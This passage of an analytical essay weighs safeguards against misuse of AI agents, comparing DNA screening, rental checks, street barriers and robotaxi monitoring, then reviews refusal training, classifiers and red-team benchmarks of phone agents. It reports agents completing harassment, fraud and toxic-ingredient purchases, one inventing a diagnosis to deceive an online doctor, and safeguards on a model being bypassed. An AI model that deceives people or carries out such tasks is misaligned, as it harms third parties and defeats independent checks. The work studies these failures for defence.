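Asking users about their purpose wouldn't help much either. Fouchier and Kawaoka had no reason to hide what they were doing, and the dispute was about whether good intentions justified the risk. Scientists who fill in the review forms today also risk their careers and future grants if they lie. An attacker who falsely claims to be a caterer risks, at worst, losing an account. Dual-use review wasn't designed to detect lies, though it is good at making honest people think about the consequences of their work.

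The number of tasks also makes board review difficult. If the supplier in the earlier example referred only one in 10,000 of its 10 million sessions to a board, the board would have 1,000 cases to review. A 90-day review would also be too slow for a caterer who needs a van this weekend.

The review makes more sense for a few severe outcomes. A supplier could let its agents help with most biology but require approval before they plan or run experiments that might produce one of the seven outcomes. People with a legitimate need for this help usually work at institutions, and many will already have written a proposal. The supplier could ask for proof that a university committee had approved the project instead of judging the science itself. That might also let in some of the professional biologists whom Anthropic's broad restrictions on Fable 5 shut out.

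Approval at the start isn't enough for a long task, because an agent may change its plan. The duty in dual-use research policy to stop work when a project becomes more dangerous would be useful here. A supplier could make the agent pause for a new check whenever its next step approaches a listed outcome, even if the original request was harmless.

Random audits are less promising for ordinary use. In the earlier example, about 9.9 million unflagged sessions included five misuses. Auditing a quarter of these sessions would require nearly 2.5 million reviews and find, on average, about one misuse. Audits would be far more practical within a small programme for biology laboratories.

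DNA screening probably has more to offer, because it works however the customer came up with the order. The July research policy similarly applies once a proposal includes plans to make new biological agents. It does not ban purely computational work, even the design of such agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

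If an agent orders DNA for someone, the seller can screen the sequence as usual, but it needs to verify the person or institution behind the order. An agent that operates laboratory equipment could follow the rule for benchtop synthesisers and get outside authorisation for each sensitive job. The agent's supplier would then not have to catch every dangerous request alone, and a user who switched to a less careful agent would still face the same check.

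This works because some DNA sequences are dangerous in themselves and very few people need them, which is not true of rental vans.

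## Vehicles used as weapons

The car is the closest precedent for a general-purpose agent. Most adults in rich countries can drive one, nearly every journey is harmless, and an attacker drives much like anyone else until the last moment. In the attacks in Magdeburg in December 2024, New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 and Munich that February, the police could tell what the driver intended only when the vehicle entered a restricted area, seconds before it reached the crowd. Preparing such an attack seldom involves a crime that might draw attention sooner. Governments and companies have worked on the problem for about a decade, and some of their measures have worked better than others.

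### Two counts of the attacks

The larger count comes from the Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University. Its *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) lists 324 attacks worldwide, the earliest in 1964. It records 270 attacks and 480 deaths between 2013 and July 2025. The United States had the most attacks (85, with 56 deaths), and China had the most deaths (163, in 20 attacks).

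Jenkins and Butterworth include attacks on the general public whatever the motive. They generally leave out attacks on people the driver knew, on soldiers and officials, and on other vehicles. They also omit the many cases of drivers pushing into Black Lives Matter protests in summer 2020, because most seem to have wanted to frighten people rather than kill them.

A second count, from March 2025, covers only terrorist attacks in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It contains 18 attacks since January 2014, which killed 152 people. Jihadists carried out 15 of them and right-wing extremists the other three.

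The shorter list includes five attacks on soldiers, police or security services, a category that the Mineta researchers exclude from the longer list. The shorter list leaves out attacks without a clear ideology, such as the one in Magdeburg, where the driver killed six people for reasons that remain unclear. In the wealthier countries that Jenkins and Butterworth study most closely, drivers with unknown motives or signs of mental disturbance carried out 77% of attacks but caused 37% of deaths.

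That helps to explain why attacks on the terrorism list killed more than eight people on average, while those in the Mineta figures for wealthier countries since 2013 killed only 1.6. Many drivers in the larger dataset had planned very little. In July 2025 a man drove into a crowd outside a Hollywood nightclub, reportedly after another venue had thrown him out, and injured at least 37 people. Checks on vehicle rental or route planning would not have applied to this attack.

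The 2016 attack in Nice also distorts both sets of figures. The driver killed 86 people in a Bastille Day crowd, more than half of all deaths on the terrorism list. In the Mineta data, whether deaths in wealthier countries are rising or falling depends on whether the trend includes Nice and the Berlin attack later that year.

Even by the larger count, these attacks are extremely rare. The United States has had about seven a year and has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so by Bayes' rule almost any alarm about a particular driver would be false. Both groups of researchers find that attacks come in clusters, apparently because a widely reported one inspires others, so a rental company might reasonably be more careful in the weeks after one. But even a tenfold increase would mean only one attack a year for every four million vehicles.

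### What rental checks could have reached

The terrorism list records how each attacker got the vehicle, so readers can work out the most that rental checks could have achieved.

| Source of the vehicle | Attacks | Deaths | Share of attacks | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by the attacker | 9 | 8 | 50% | 5% |
| Rented | 7 | 127 | 39% | 84% |
| Stolen | 2 | 17 | 11% | 11% |

Checks on renters could have covered 39% of the attacks, which caused 84% of the deaths. Without the Nice attack, which used a rented lorry, the figures fall to 35% and 62%. The list omits the London Bridge attack of June 2017, in which three men in a hired van killed eight people, most of them with knives. Adding it would raise the share of attacks to 42% and leave the share of deaths at 84%.

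Attackers have also used rented vehicles in mass killings that fall outside the list's definition of terrorism. The Magdeburg driver had rented his vehicle, as had the man who killed at least ten people in Toronto in 2018.

These are upper limits, because a check can apply to an attack without stopping it. The Nice attacker delivered goods for a living, so he could have given anyone who asked an ordinary reason for hiring a lorry. However, the table includes only attacks that went ahead, so it would omit any that a suspicious clerk prevented by turning the attacker away for good.

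An attacker who can't rent a vehicle may use one he already owns, as half of the attackers on the list did. Refusing the rental might still save lives, because attacks with rented vehicles killed an average of 18 people, or about seven if Nice is excluded, while attacks with the driver's own vehicle killed an average of fewer than one. Some of this difference must come from the attackers, since someone who rents has probably planned more carefully and would be dangerous in any vehicle. The table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the attacker and how much to the vehicle.

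### How companies check renters

Britain has had a national scheme since December 2018. It is voluntary, and its current rules are in the Department for Transport's *The Rental Vehicle Security Scheme code of practice* (2026). Every participating company should take only electronic payments, appoint a security contact, train staff to recognise suspicious behaviour, and share data with the police when the law allows. The other checks depend on the type of business:

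- At a rental counter, staff should compare the photograph on the driving licence with the person collecting the vehicle. They should ask what a customer wants a van for and, before hiring out a large commercial vehicle, check the official register of lorry operators.
- Car clubs, which rent out shared vehicles to members, should check a selfie against a driving licence, or use a code from the licensing agency, before giving a new member access. They should review each member's identity at least every 12 months.
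- Peer-to-peer platforms, through which people rent out their own cars, should check both the owner and the renter in the same way, and review active customers every year.

The lorry check is the most discriminating of these because a haulage company can point to an entry in a public register, which is much harder to invent than a story. Customers without an operator's licence may still have a good reason to hire a lorry, so under the code, staff should ask them more questions instead of turning them away.

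The caterer and the attacker would both tell the rental clerk they were catering, but the clerk might notice that the attacker seemed vague about the food. An agent's supplier has less to go on. The clerk can still notice this if an agent made the booking, because somebody has to collect the van. Car clubs and peer-to-peer platforms can lose this advantage. Their codes rely on identity checks, and neither includes a question about the purpose of a particular trip.

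The rental industry has offered to go further. In a letter to the coroner investigating the 2017 Westminster Bridge attack, in which the driver used a hired car, the trade association BVRLA (2019) said its members were willing to share rental data in bulk so that the authorities could compare customers with their records on crime and terrorism. The association warned that this would need legal safeguards and considerable resources to connect the databases. It also pointed out that it had originally called for a mandatory scheme, and that the government's scheme was not mandatory.

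Matching names works only if the attacker is already on a list. The day after the Westminster attack, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had once investigated the attacker as a peripheral figure but that he was not part of the current intelligence picture. A list of current suspects would therefore have missed him. A list of everyone MI5 had ever looked into might have included him, along with many people who had ordinary reasons to rent a vehicle. The 2026 code provides for sharing customer data when the police request it, which is much less than the industry offered.

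The New Orleans attacker had rented a pickup truck through Turo, a car-sharing company whose ChatGPT app finds vehicles for a trip. *2025 New Orleans Truck Attack* (2025), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, argues that peer-to-peer rental weakens the usual defence because a private owner has less chance than a trained clerk to notice odd behaviour. Turo checks customers' identities and backgrounds, but said after the attack that it did not believe the renter had a criminal record that would have marked him as a security threat. It also acknowledged that it could not predict what renters would do.

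ICCT avoids overstating the platform's role. The attacker may have used Turo simply because it was cheap, familiar or had the vehicle he wanted. Earlier attackers who hired vehicles apparently went to conventional companies, where staff did not stop them either.

There seems to be no public evidence that renter checks have prevented an attack. The terrorism list includes no attacks in Britain between the launch of its scheme and March 2025, but terrorist attacks with vehicles became much rarer across the West over the same period. The last British attack before the launch involved the driver's own car. Jenkins and Butterworth say only that checks on people who rent large vehicles "can contribute to security, but are difficult". That seems fair, and the checks are cheap enough to be worth doing on that basis.

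### Street barriers

The evidence is stronger for barriers than for any other response, partly because engineers can test them directly, whereas nobody can run a comparable test of whether a rental clerk would spot an attacker. The French company La Barrière Automatique, for example, makes a retractable bollard that can withstand a 7.5-tonne lorry travelling at 80 kilometres an hour.

Most of the deaths also occur in a few kinds of place. In the wealthier countries, Jenkins and Butterworth count 46 attacks on public gatherings and pedestrianised streets since 2013. These made up 29% of attacks but caused 77% of deaths, or about 65% excluding Nice. Attacks outside public buildings were nearly as common (42 cases) but killed only four people. A city that secures its busiest pedestrian areas and largest events can therefore protect against much of the danger without putting bollards on every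 street.

Barriers have visibly limited the harm in some attacks. In 2007 bollards kept the attackers' car from getting inside the terminal at Glasgow Airport, and the only person who died was one of the attackers. In August 2018 a driver hit cyclists and pedestrians near the Houses of Parliament in London before crashing into a security barrier, injuring three people and killing no one. We can't know how many people either driver would have killed without the barriers.

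The failures mostly involve missing or incomplete barriers. New Orleans had begun replacing the permanent bollards on Bourbon Street in November 2024, and on the night of the attack it relied on temporary barriers and parked police cars. In Liverpool in May 2025, police had closed the streets around a football parade, but a driver got into the restricted area and injured more than 50 people. These cases are evidence for putting barriers at every entrance and keeping the entrances protected while a city upgrades them.

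Jenkins and Butterworth call it "effective" to keep vehicles out of places where large numbers of people gather. This is an expert judgment, as no city has measured the effect by assigning barriers to streets at random. Attackers may also move to another crowd, and there are too many markets, queues and bus stops to protect them all, so security researchers still describe vehicle attacks as very difficult to defend against. But an attacker who has to choose a smaller or more scattered crowd will probably kill fewer people, so barriers can reduce the harm from an attack even if it moves elsewhere.

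A street barrier stops a caterer's van as well as an attacker's, but the caterer can unload before the street closes or go through a checkpoint where someone looks inside the van. Barriers inconvenience the few people who need to drive into a crowded place at a crowded time, while everyone else can rent vans and plan routes as before. They work equally well whether the attacker planned the journey with an agent, with a paper map or not at all.

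### Limits built into vehicles

Carmakers could try to build restrictions on misuse into the vehicle itself. Automatic emergency braking, which slows a vehicle when its sensors detect an imminent collision, is the most promising candidate because it works regardless of the driver's motives.

The usual evidence that automatic braking can limit a vehicle attack comes from Berlin, where a man drove a stolen lorry into a Christmas market crowd in December 2016 and killed 12 people. About a week later, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported that the lorry had stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic brakes had responded to the first impact. If so, this safety feature may have saved many lives.

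The account is plausible, since European rules already required emergency braking on most new heavy lorries. But it rests on press reports from soon after the attack and concerns a single crash. Manufacturers designed these systems for distracted or slow drivers, so success in preventing accidents doesn't show how well the systems would work against a driver who wants to hit people. Emergency braking is worth having anyway, so it would be reasonable to count any protection against attacks as a bonus.

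Drones have a longer record of built-in limits. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used geofencing, which compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. In the most sensitive areas, such as around major airports, the drone would not take off unless DJI had given the pilot an unlock.

In January 2025 DJI announced that it would replace its mandatory geofencing limits in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. It said that American regulators had never required geofencing and hold the pilot responsible for where a drone goes. Most drones must also now broadcast an identification signal under a rule called Remote ID, which DJI said gives the authorities another way to enforce the law. The company added that the limits had delayed people who had permission to fly, including emergency services, and that a similar change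 in Europe the year before had produced no evidence of greater risk.

The announcement came days after a small drone damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, objected that there was substantial evidence over the years that geofencing had made aviation safer.

Both sides could be right about different pilots. Geofencing is well suited to stopping people who don't know about a restriction or haven't checked for one, and they probably account for most flights into restricted airspace. A warning may stop many of them too. But someone planning harm can dismiss the warning, and identification will deter them only if they care about getting caught. DJI's evidence from Europe comes from the company itself, and attacks are so rare that one year without an increase is weak evidence about them.

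DJI's unlocks were a small version of what AI companies now call trusted access, in which verified users get permissions that others lack. The company had chosen to decide who could fly where, although no law required it or its competitors to do so. A supplier that adds its own limits to an agent is in much the same position. Its mistaken refusals frustrate customers, who can then move to a rival.

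### When nobody is driving

In all 18 attacks on the terrorism list, the attacker had to be in the vehicle, which put them in danger. Jenkins and Butterworth count 350 attackers in their 324 cases, and 96 of those attackers (about 27%) died. They compare this with the odds of death for a British infantryman in the trenches of the First World War, which they put at 29%. Most of the surviving attackers could expect a long prison sentence.

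They suggest that this risk helps explain why vehicle attacks have not spread as aircraft hijackings did. Hijackers seized 303 airliners between 1968 and 1972. None of the 225 hijackers in the first two years died, and some received asylum or a quick release. In 1972, by contrast, 21 of 120 died. The United States began screening every passenger in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. (Jenkins and Butterworth put a hijacker's risk of death over the five years at about 10%, but this divides deaths by hijackings. Their own yearly figures imply 30 deaths among 605 hijackers, or 5%.)

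Airport security and the danger to hijackers increased at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Airport staff also have an advantage over rental companies, because they look for weapons, which hardly any passenger needs on board, and don't have to work out what anyone intends.

The 27% figure is weaker evidence of deterrence than it may appear, because it covers only people who attacked and leaves out those who decided against it. Some attackers want to die, but others who have considered an attack do not, and they may be the larger group. A vehicle that could carry out an attack by itself would remove the danger to them.

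Security services noticed this possibility early. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Black, 2018) reported that the Finnish security company F-Secure had found "concrete evidence" of Islamic State's interest in self-driving cars. The FBI expected the technology to bring new threats and new opportunities for the police.

Today's robotaxis are poorly suited to use as weapons. A passenger chooses the destination but doesn't steer, and the software is supposed to brake for pedestrians whoever is on board. This restricts the harmful act itself, which is more effective than any check on the passenger's purpose could be. An attacker would first have to take control of the software, and one who took over an operator's central systems might compromise more than one vehicle. Securing the fleet is therefore more important than screening its customers.

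Unlike a rental company, the operator of a self-driving fleet also has a record of every journey, cameras inside and outside each car, and staff who can stop a vehicle remotely. It could also keep the fleet away from a street festival for a day by changing a map. These advantages come from running a fleet rather than from removing the driver. A privately owned self-driving car may have nobody monitoring it, much as a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what people do with the copies.

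### Two rides with Waymo

Two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 show how useful the records and remote control are in practice. Both involved Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

In January a man rode in a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, left the car waiting outside, and returned with a large haul of stolen activewear. *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the theft took less than three minutes and that the police were still looking for him in June. His account and credit card did not lead the police to him. Investigators did not file a warrant to search the vehicle until April, when Waymo no longer had the footage from inside it. The outside cameras had recorded nothing useful because the system had blurred faces to protect privacy.

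In *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*, Paul (2026) reports that the car had about 29 cameras. "I would think it would be easier to solve in a Waymo," a police sergeant told the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

Waymo could have kept the footage longer, verified its customers more strictly or stored unblurred faces. The police could also have requested the footage sooner, which would not have affected other passengers. The other measures would reduce the privacy of everyone who rides in a Waymo or walks past one, and a theft of leggings probably does not justify that. A supplier that keeps logs of what its agents do has to make a similar choice, usually before it knows which logs anyone will need.

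In the other case, on 6 July, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo were drinking alcohol in a Waymo and firing soft water beads out of it with toy guns. Waymo's staff saw them on the cabin camera and called the police. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that the staff also steered the car remotely into a car park. According to FOX LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*, the police said that a Waymo operator had told the teenagers the car was having problems and was disabled.

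The police understood that someone was firing a gun from a moving vehicle. The Next Web (2026) reported that video from the scene showed several officers pointing weapons at the car, with a police dog behind them. The teenagers could have got out before the police arrived, but they stayed. Officers released them to their parents without arresting them. In NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), a police spokesperson said charges were still possible, depending on what the video showed.

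This was only partly a false positive. The teenagers were drinking and shooting things out of the window, and a person watching a video feed could easily mistake a toy gun for a real one. Calling the police quickly was defensible, but the mistake left two children facing drawn weapons, which is much worse than having a request wrongly refused.

A similar alert in September was correct. Waymo told the San Francisco police about a gun in one of its cars, and officers found two juveniles with a loaded rifle (*Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle*, 2026). Two alerts are far too few to estimate an error rate, and there are no public figures on how often Waymo's staff look into a car and find nothing wrong.

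Live monitoring worked in San Mateo because the behaviour was visible and somebody was watching. A remote observer would have noticed much less in the burglar's case, since a passenger who asks a taxi to wait and comes back carrying clothes looks like a shopper. In Los Angeles the year before, police caught a man who allegedly tried to escape from a grocery robbery in a Waymo. Officers already at the scene knew about the crime and got the car to pull over.

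Passengers may not realise how much an operator can see. Under a policy quoted in KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), Waymo's support staff may watch live video "in more urgent circumstances", and the company may share data with the police to comply with the law or protect people. When NPR asked several experts whether this was reasonable, Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, compared the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubted that passengers know how companies will use the recordings, and warned against using a duty to report crimes as a pretext for collecting everything.

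Schneier's comparison fits the San Mateo case, where a human driver would probably have told the teenagers to stop, but it fits recordings less well, because a driver who glances in the mirror doesn't create a file that the police can request months later. An operator could keep most of the safety benefit by allowing live access in emergencies and deleting ordinary footage quickly. Waymo seems to do something close to this, which is why the burglary remains unsolved.

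Neither a cabin camera nor remote control would have exposed the attacker who wants a van. On camera he would look like any other passenger, and he would be travelling to a street event that thousands of other people were also visiting. Remote control would help only if he did something visibly dangerous while there was still time to stop the vehicle.

### Congress asks for a report

H.R. 1608, the U.S. Congress' *Department of Homeland Security Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to report within 180 days on threats from vehicles and ways to counter them. The report would have to cover the possible misuse of self-driving cars and ride-sharing services, including attacks on their software. It would also have to describe the department's work with rental companies and its research on barriers and geofencing, and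 recommend how to develop technology that disables vehicles remotely.

The bill also calls for recommendations on software that flags suspicious driving in real time, and on technology to disable or divert a vehicle "before it becomes a threat". Like any other detector, such software would have trouble with rare events, and a false alarm that stopped a car on a motorway could kill someone. The department would have to describe how it had consulted privacy and civil rights groups. It would submit the full report in classified form and could add a public summary.

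H.R. 1608 would not require rental companies to check anyone or cities to install anything, which may be why it passed the House so easily, by 400 votes to 15, on 17 November 2025. The Senate sent it to its homeland security committee the next day. LegiScan (2025), a service that tracks legislation, still listed it there in September 2026, with no further action. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

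## Judging the task an agent is given

The supplier of an AI agent can judge the task itself, because it can read the request and, if the agent runs on its servers, follow every step the agent takes. A vehicle rental company, by contrast, usually learns little about a journey once the customer has the keys. Suppliers judge tasks partly by training the model to refuse harmful ones, and partly by running a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that looks for signs of misuse.

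### What a refusal and a classifier can see

Models learn to refuse during the same training that makes them useful. In a common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score well. *Misalignment or misuse*, a paper by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, explains that developers usually aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, and that these aims can conflict. For example, when a user requests something dangerous, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

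The model that runs an agent has a lot of information about the task. A phone agent typically receives the user's goal, a picture of the current screen and a record of its recent actions before it chooses the next one. It can refuse at the start or partway through, perhaps after a web page reveals what a product is for. But the same model has to finish the task and judge whether to abandon it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can also remove most of the refusals with a little more training.

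A classifier can use only what the supplier feeds into it, which may be the request, the model's output or the model's internal activity. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 use a probe to check the model's internal activity and a classifier to make the final decision on whatever the probe flags. A supplier can replace a classifier without retraining the model, as Anthropic did within three weeks of the June export order. However, people who run a published model on their own machines can leave the classifier out.

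In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. The UK's AI Security Institute bypassed them on single requests within a few hours, though it did not get the agent to finish a long malicious task in the short time available. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous ability is still in the model.

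### Phone agents that rarely refuse

In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing on its screen. They wrote 144 tasks by hand, based on six laws and regulations and 34 official disclosures about real violations. The tasks covered harassment, false information, unfair competition, social polarisation, fraud and illegal purchases. The team then used an AI model to adapt the tasks to 27 commercial apps, and kept 1,381 versions after checking them.

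A task counts as misuse in this study if completing it would break one of the rules. That makes the labels consistent, but the rules and most of the apps are Chinese, and some of the rules are broad. About 12% of the original tasks fall under social polarisation, which includes arguing against marriage and flaunting wealth. Many people would not want an agent to refuse such tasks.

The researchers tested the agents at three levels:

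- In the first-step test, an agent saw the phone's home screen and one of the 1,381 tasks, and chose a single action. This shows only whether it refused immediately.
- In the recorded-path test, an agent worked through screenshots that the researchers had saved while doing 144 of the tasks themselves. It failed if any of its actions departed from the recording.
- In the real-phone test, five of the agents attempted 50 tasks from start to finish. A person approved every action and intercepted the final harmful one, such as tapping "send".

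The table gives the results as percentages. The first four agents use commercial models, and the rest use open ones.

| Agent | Refused at first step | Refused on recorded path | Completed on recorded path | Refused on real phone | Completed on real phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 6.3 | 76 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9 | 15.3 | 34.0 | – | – |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5 | 8.3 | 27.1 | 20 | 78 |
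| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 4.9 | 39.6 | 14 | 86 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2 | 2.8 | 53.5 | – | – |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0 | 0 | 29.9 | 0 | 96 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | – | – |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 | 78 |

The ninth agent, a smaller version of GUI-Owl, never refused either. On the real phone, the five agents completed an average of 68.8% of the tasks, though GPT-5.4's completion rate was far from the others'. GPT-5.4 also refused twice as often on the phone as it did at the first step, so a test that stops after one action can miss many refusals.

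The recorded-path test measures refusals much better than completions. Its results matched those from the real phone on whether an agent refused in roughly 90% of cases, but the overall outcome matched in only 109 of 250. When the outcomes differed, the agent had usually succeeded on the phone by a different route from the recorded one, so the completion rates on the recorded path are best read as minimums.

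Most of the commercial agents refused more often when the wording of the task revealed the harm. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but 1.4% of fraud tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks but 5.9% of false-information tasks. GPT-5.4 was the exception, refusing 41.7% of fraud tasks. Nearly every agent had its highest completion rate on fraud tasks, many of which consist of ordinary steps such as sending a message or posting contact details.

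In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.8 was buying an ingredient for a highly toxic substance when it found that the product required a prescription. Nobody had told it to lie, but it invented a diagnosis, got a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. The doctor was supposed to be an independent check on the purchase. A user who would have hesitated to deceive a doctor in person could get the ingredient without doing so, much as people in the die-roll experiments could profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

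### Recognising harm and acting anyway

Many of the agents could identify the tasks as harmful. Sun and colleagues took the 144 tasks from the recorded-path test and asked six of the models to judge them instead of carrying them out. Qwen3.5-Plus identified 93.1% as harmful, though it had refused only 2.2% at the first step. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% and had refused none. Even GPT-5.4, which identified 96.5%, had refused only 37.9%.

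The researchers looked for an explanation inside two of the open models and found units in each that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones. These units were much less active when the model had to perform a harmful task than when it had to judge the same task. Training the models to use phones may have weakened their earlier safety training. Or models may learn to refuse in question-and-answer conversations but not fully carry this over to actions.

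Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, because asking whether a task is harmful can prime the model to detect harm. The comparison was also fairly easy, because the harmless tasks came from a general collection of phone tasks and weren't innocent versions of the harmful ones. A model could do well without being able to distinguish two similar requests with different purposes.

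The gap suggests a simple defence, which is to have a separate model judge each request before the agent starts. A small Qwen model caught all 144 harmful tasks but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Sun and colleagues consider this the best overall defence they tested. But blocking every request the small model flags would turn away far too many legitimate users, and the model might wrongly flag honest requests that resemble misuse even more often.

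The other defences had different costs:

- A safety reminder in the agent's standing instructions was cheap but weak. It raised Seed's refusal rate from 8.3% to 27.8% and had no effect on the three small open models.
- Making the agent review its own output raised Seed's refusal rate to 95.1%. Each task then took about 2.7 times as long, and Seed completed 67% of ordinary phone tasks instead of 72%. The same method raised GUI-Owl's refusals from zero to 47.9%, but AutoGLM's only to 4.9%.
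- Artificially strengthening the safety-related units raised GUI-Owl's refusal rate from zero to between 62% and 65%, and added about 10% to the time per task. Its success on ordinary tasks fell by between 1.5 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on the strength of the intervention.

All three depend on a supplier that wants to prevent misuse, so they would not stop someone from misusing an open model at home. The small open models are already practical for this. GUI-Owl averaged 58 seconds per task on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 78 seconds for the researchers working by hand.

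### When the agent serves its user faithfully

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a conflict between alignment and misuse that gives a more general reason to expect capable agents to assist misusers. An AI system that ignored its users' goals would be useless for carrying out a long malicious plan, so misusers benefit when developers make systems pursue their users' goals.

Training a model to be harmless tends to make it less dangerous. However, *Misalignment or misuse* argues that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with, even without harmlessness training. It also points out that the same techniques can align a model with whoever controls it, so a developer, or someone who has obtained the weights, can use these techniques to replace good goals with bad ones.

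One possible way to avoid the conflict is to build an agent that actively resists misuse, which a highly capable agent might do very well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers will build one, because customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and many safety researchers want AI systems that people can correct and therefore also redirect. Another option is to align the system with the interests of everyone it could affect, instead of only its user. They accept that this would remove the conflict in principle, but note that current training methods leave room for others to override that alignment.

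The phone study partly supports this argument. The agents that developers had specially trained to use phones never refused. But Qwen3.5-Plus, a general-purpose model, hardly ever refused either, so specialised training can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4's behaviour also shows that developers can make an agent more cautious if they want to. Sun and colleagues did not report how well GPT-5.4 handled ordinary phone tasks, so the effect of its caution on those tasks is unknown.

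Even an agent that wanted to protect the crowd would not know that the attacker's request for a van put anyone in danger. (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on social measures, including checks on customers, partly because these seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other.)

### Tests that announce the harm

Most misuse benchmarks avoid this difficulty by making the harm obvious. AgentHarm, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Work on robots has also used obvious harms. *Misalignment or misuse* cites experiments in which Alexander Robey and colleagues tested whether robots and a driving system controlled by language models would follow orders such as hitting pedestrians and delivering a bomb.

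These tests are useful because an agent that obeys such orders will obey almost anything. But a perfect score on them would reveal very little about how an agent handles a request for a van and a route. The driving test also differs from that request because the system has to carry out the collision itself, so the harm appears in its own actions. An agent that only plans the journey finishes its work before the attacker does anything wrong.

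Including ambiguous requests in a test makes the results harder to interpret, because the same request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT, a chatbot rather than an agent, on 55 plain requests related to surveillance and received substantive guidance for 33. Some of the requests resembled normal technical work, such as building a facial recognition system that uses several cameras, which either an airport or a secret police force might want. The paper contrasts its approach with that of SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 prompts that leaves out any request that could plausibly be benign.

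A benchmark that excludes ambiguous requests can score every refusal as correct, but it leaves out the cases where judging the task is hardest. Including those cases lets a benchmark count refusals, but not determine how many there should have been. OpenSafeIntent's matched prompts are a better design, though they too depend on some difference in wording.

Hussain also found that ChatGPT sometimes stated a refusal and then gave detailed instructions or working code. Counting stated refusals can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. This is less of a problem in the phone study, where a refusal counted only if the agent also stopped working on the task.

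### Harmless steps that add up

Sometimes each step of a task is harmless, but the steps are harmful in combination. Sun and colleagues describe how an action can become harmful through repetition or because of its setting. For example, someone might report a rival's posts in bulk to get them removed. A comment that no face is visible may be helpful on a broken video feed but insulting on a real person's livestream.

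Ordinary items can also become dangerous in combination. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to buy sets of products that could together produce toxic substances or an explosive reaction. None of them refused at any step. GPT-5.4's failure is the most informative because it had refused 76% of the tasks in the main real-phone test.

Even an accurate judge will miss this kind of harm if it looks at one action at a time, because each message, purchase or report would pass on its own. The supplier needs a judge that considers the user's goal, the actions so far and the likely result together. The agent's model is well placed to do this because it already has the goal, while a classifier can do it only if the supplier gives it the same information. Judging a single task is not enough when the steps are spread over many sessions.

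Looking at the whole task helps most when there are few innocent reasons to combine its parts. A supplier could reasonably question an order for chemicals that hardly anyone needs together. A task involving a street event, a van and a route gives less reason for suspicion, because caterers, musicians and market traders combine these every weekend.

### The price of a wide safety margin

Cybersecurity shows what happens when a supplier blocks ambiguous tasks anyway. In a post about Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

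- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging power systems, offer much more to attackers than to defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual-use work includes breaking into a system to test its defences and writing code that exploits a flaw. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
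- Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is more often defensive. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign work includes fixing known flaws, debugging and managing software updates. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic says that in the high-risk category, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier that is given only the task has neither piece of information, so the company has to block both kinds of work or allow both.

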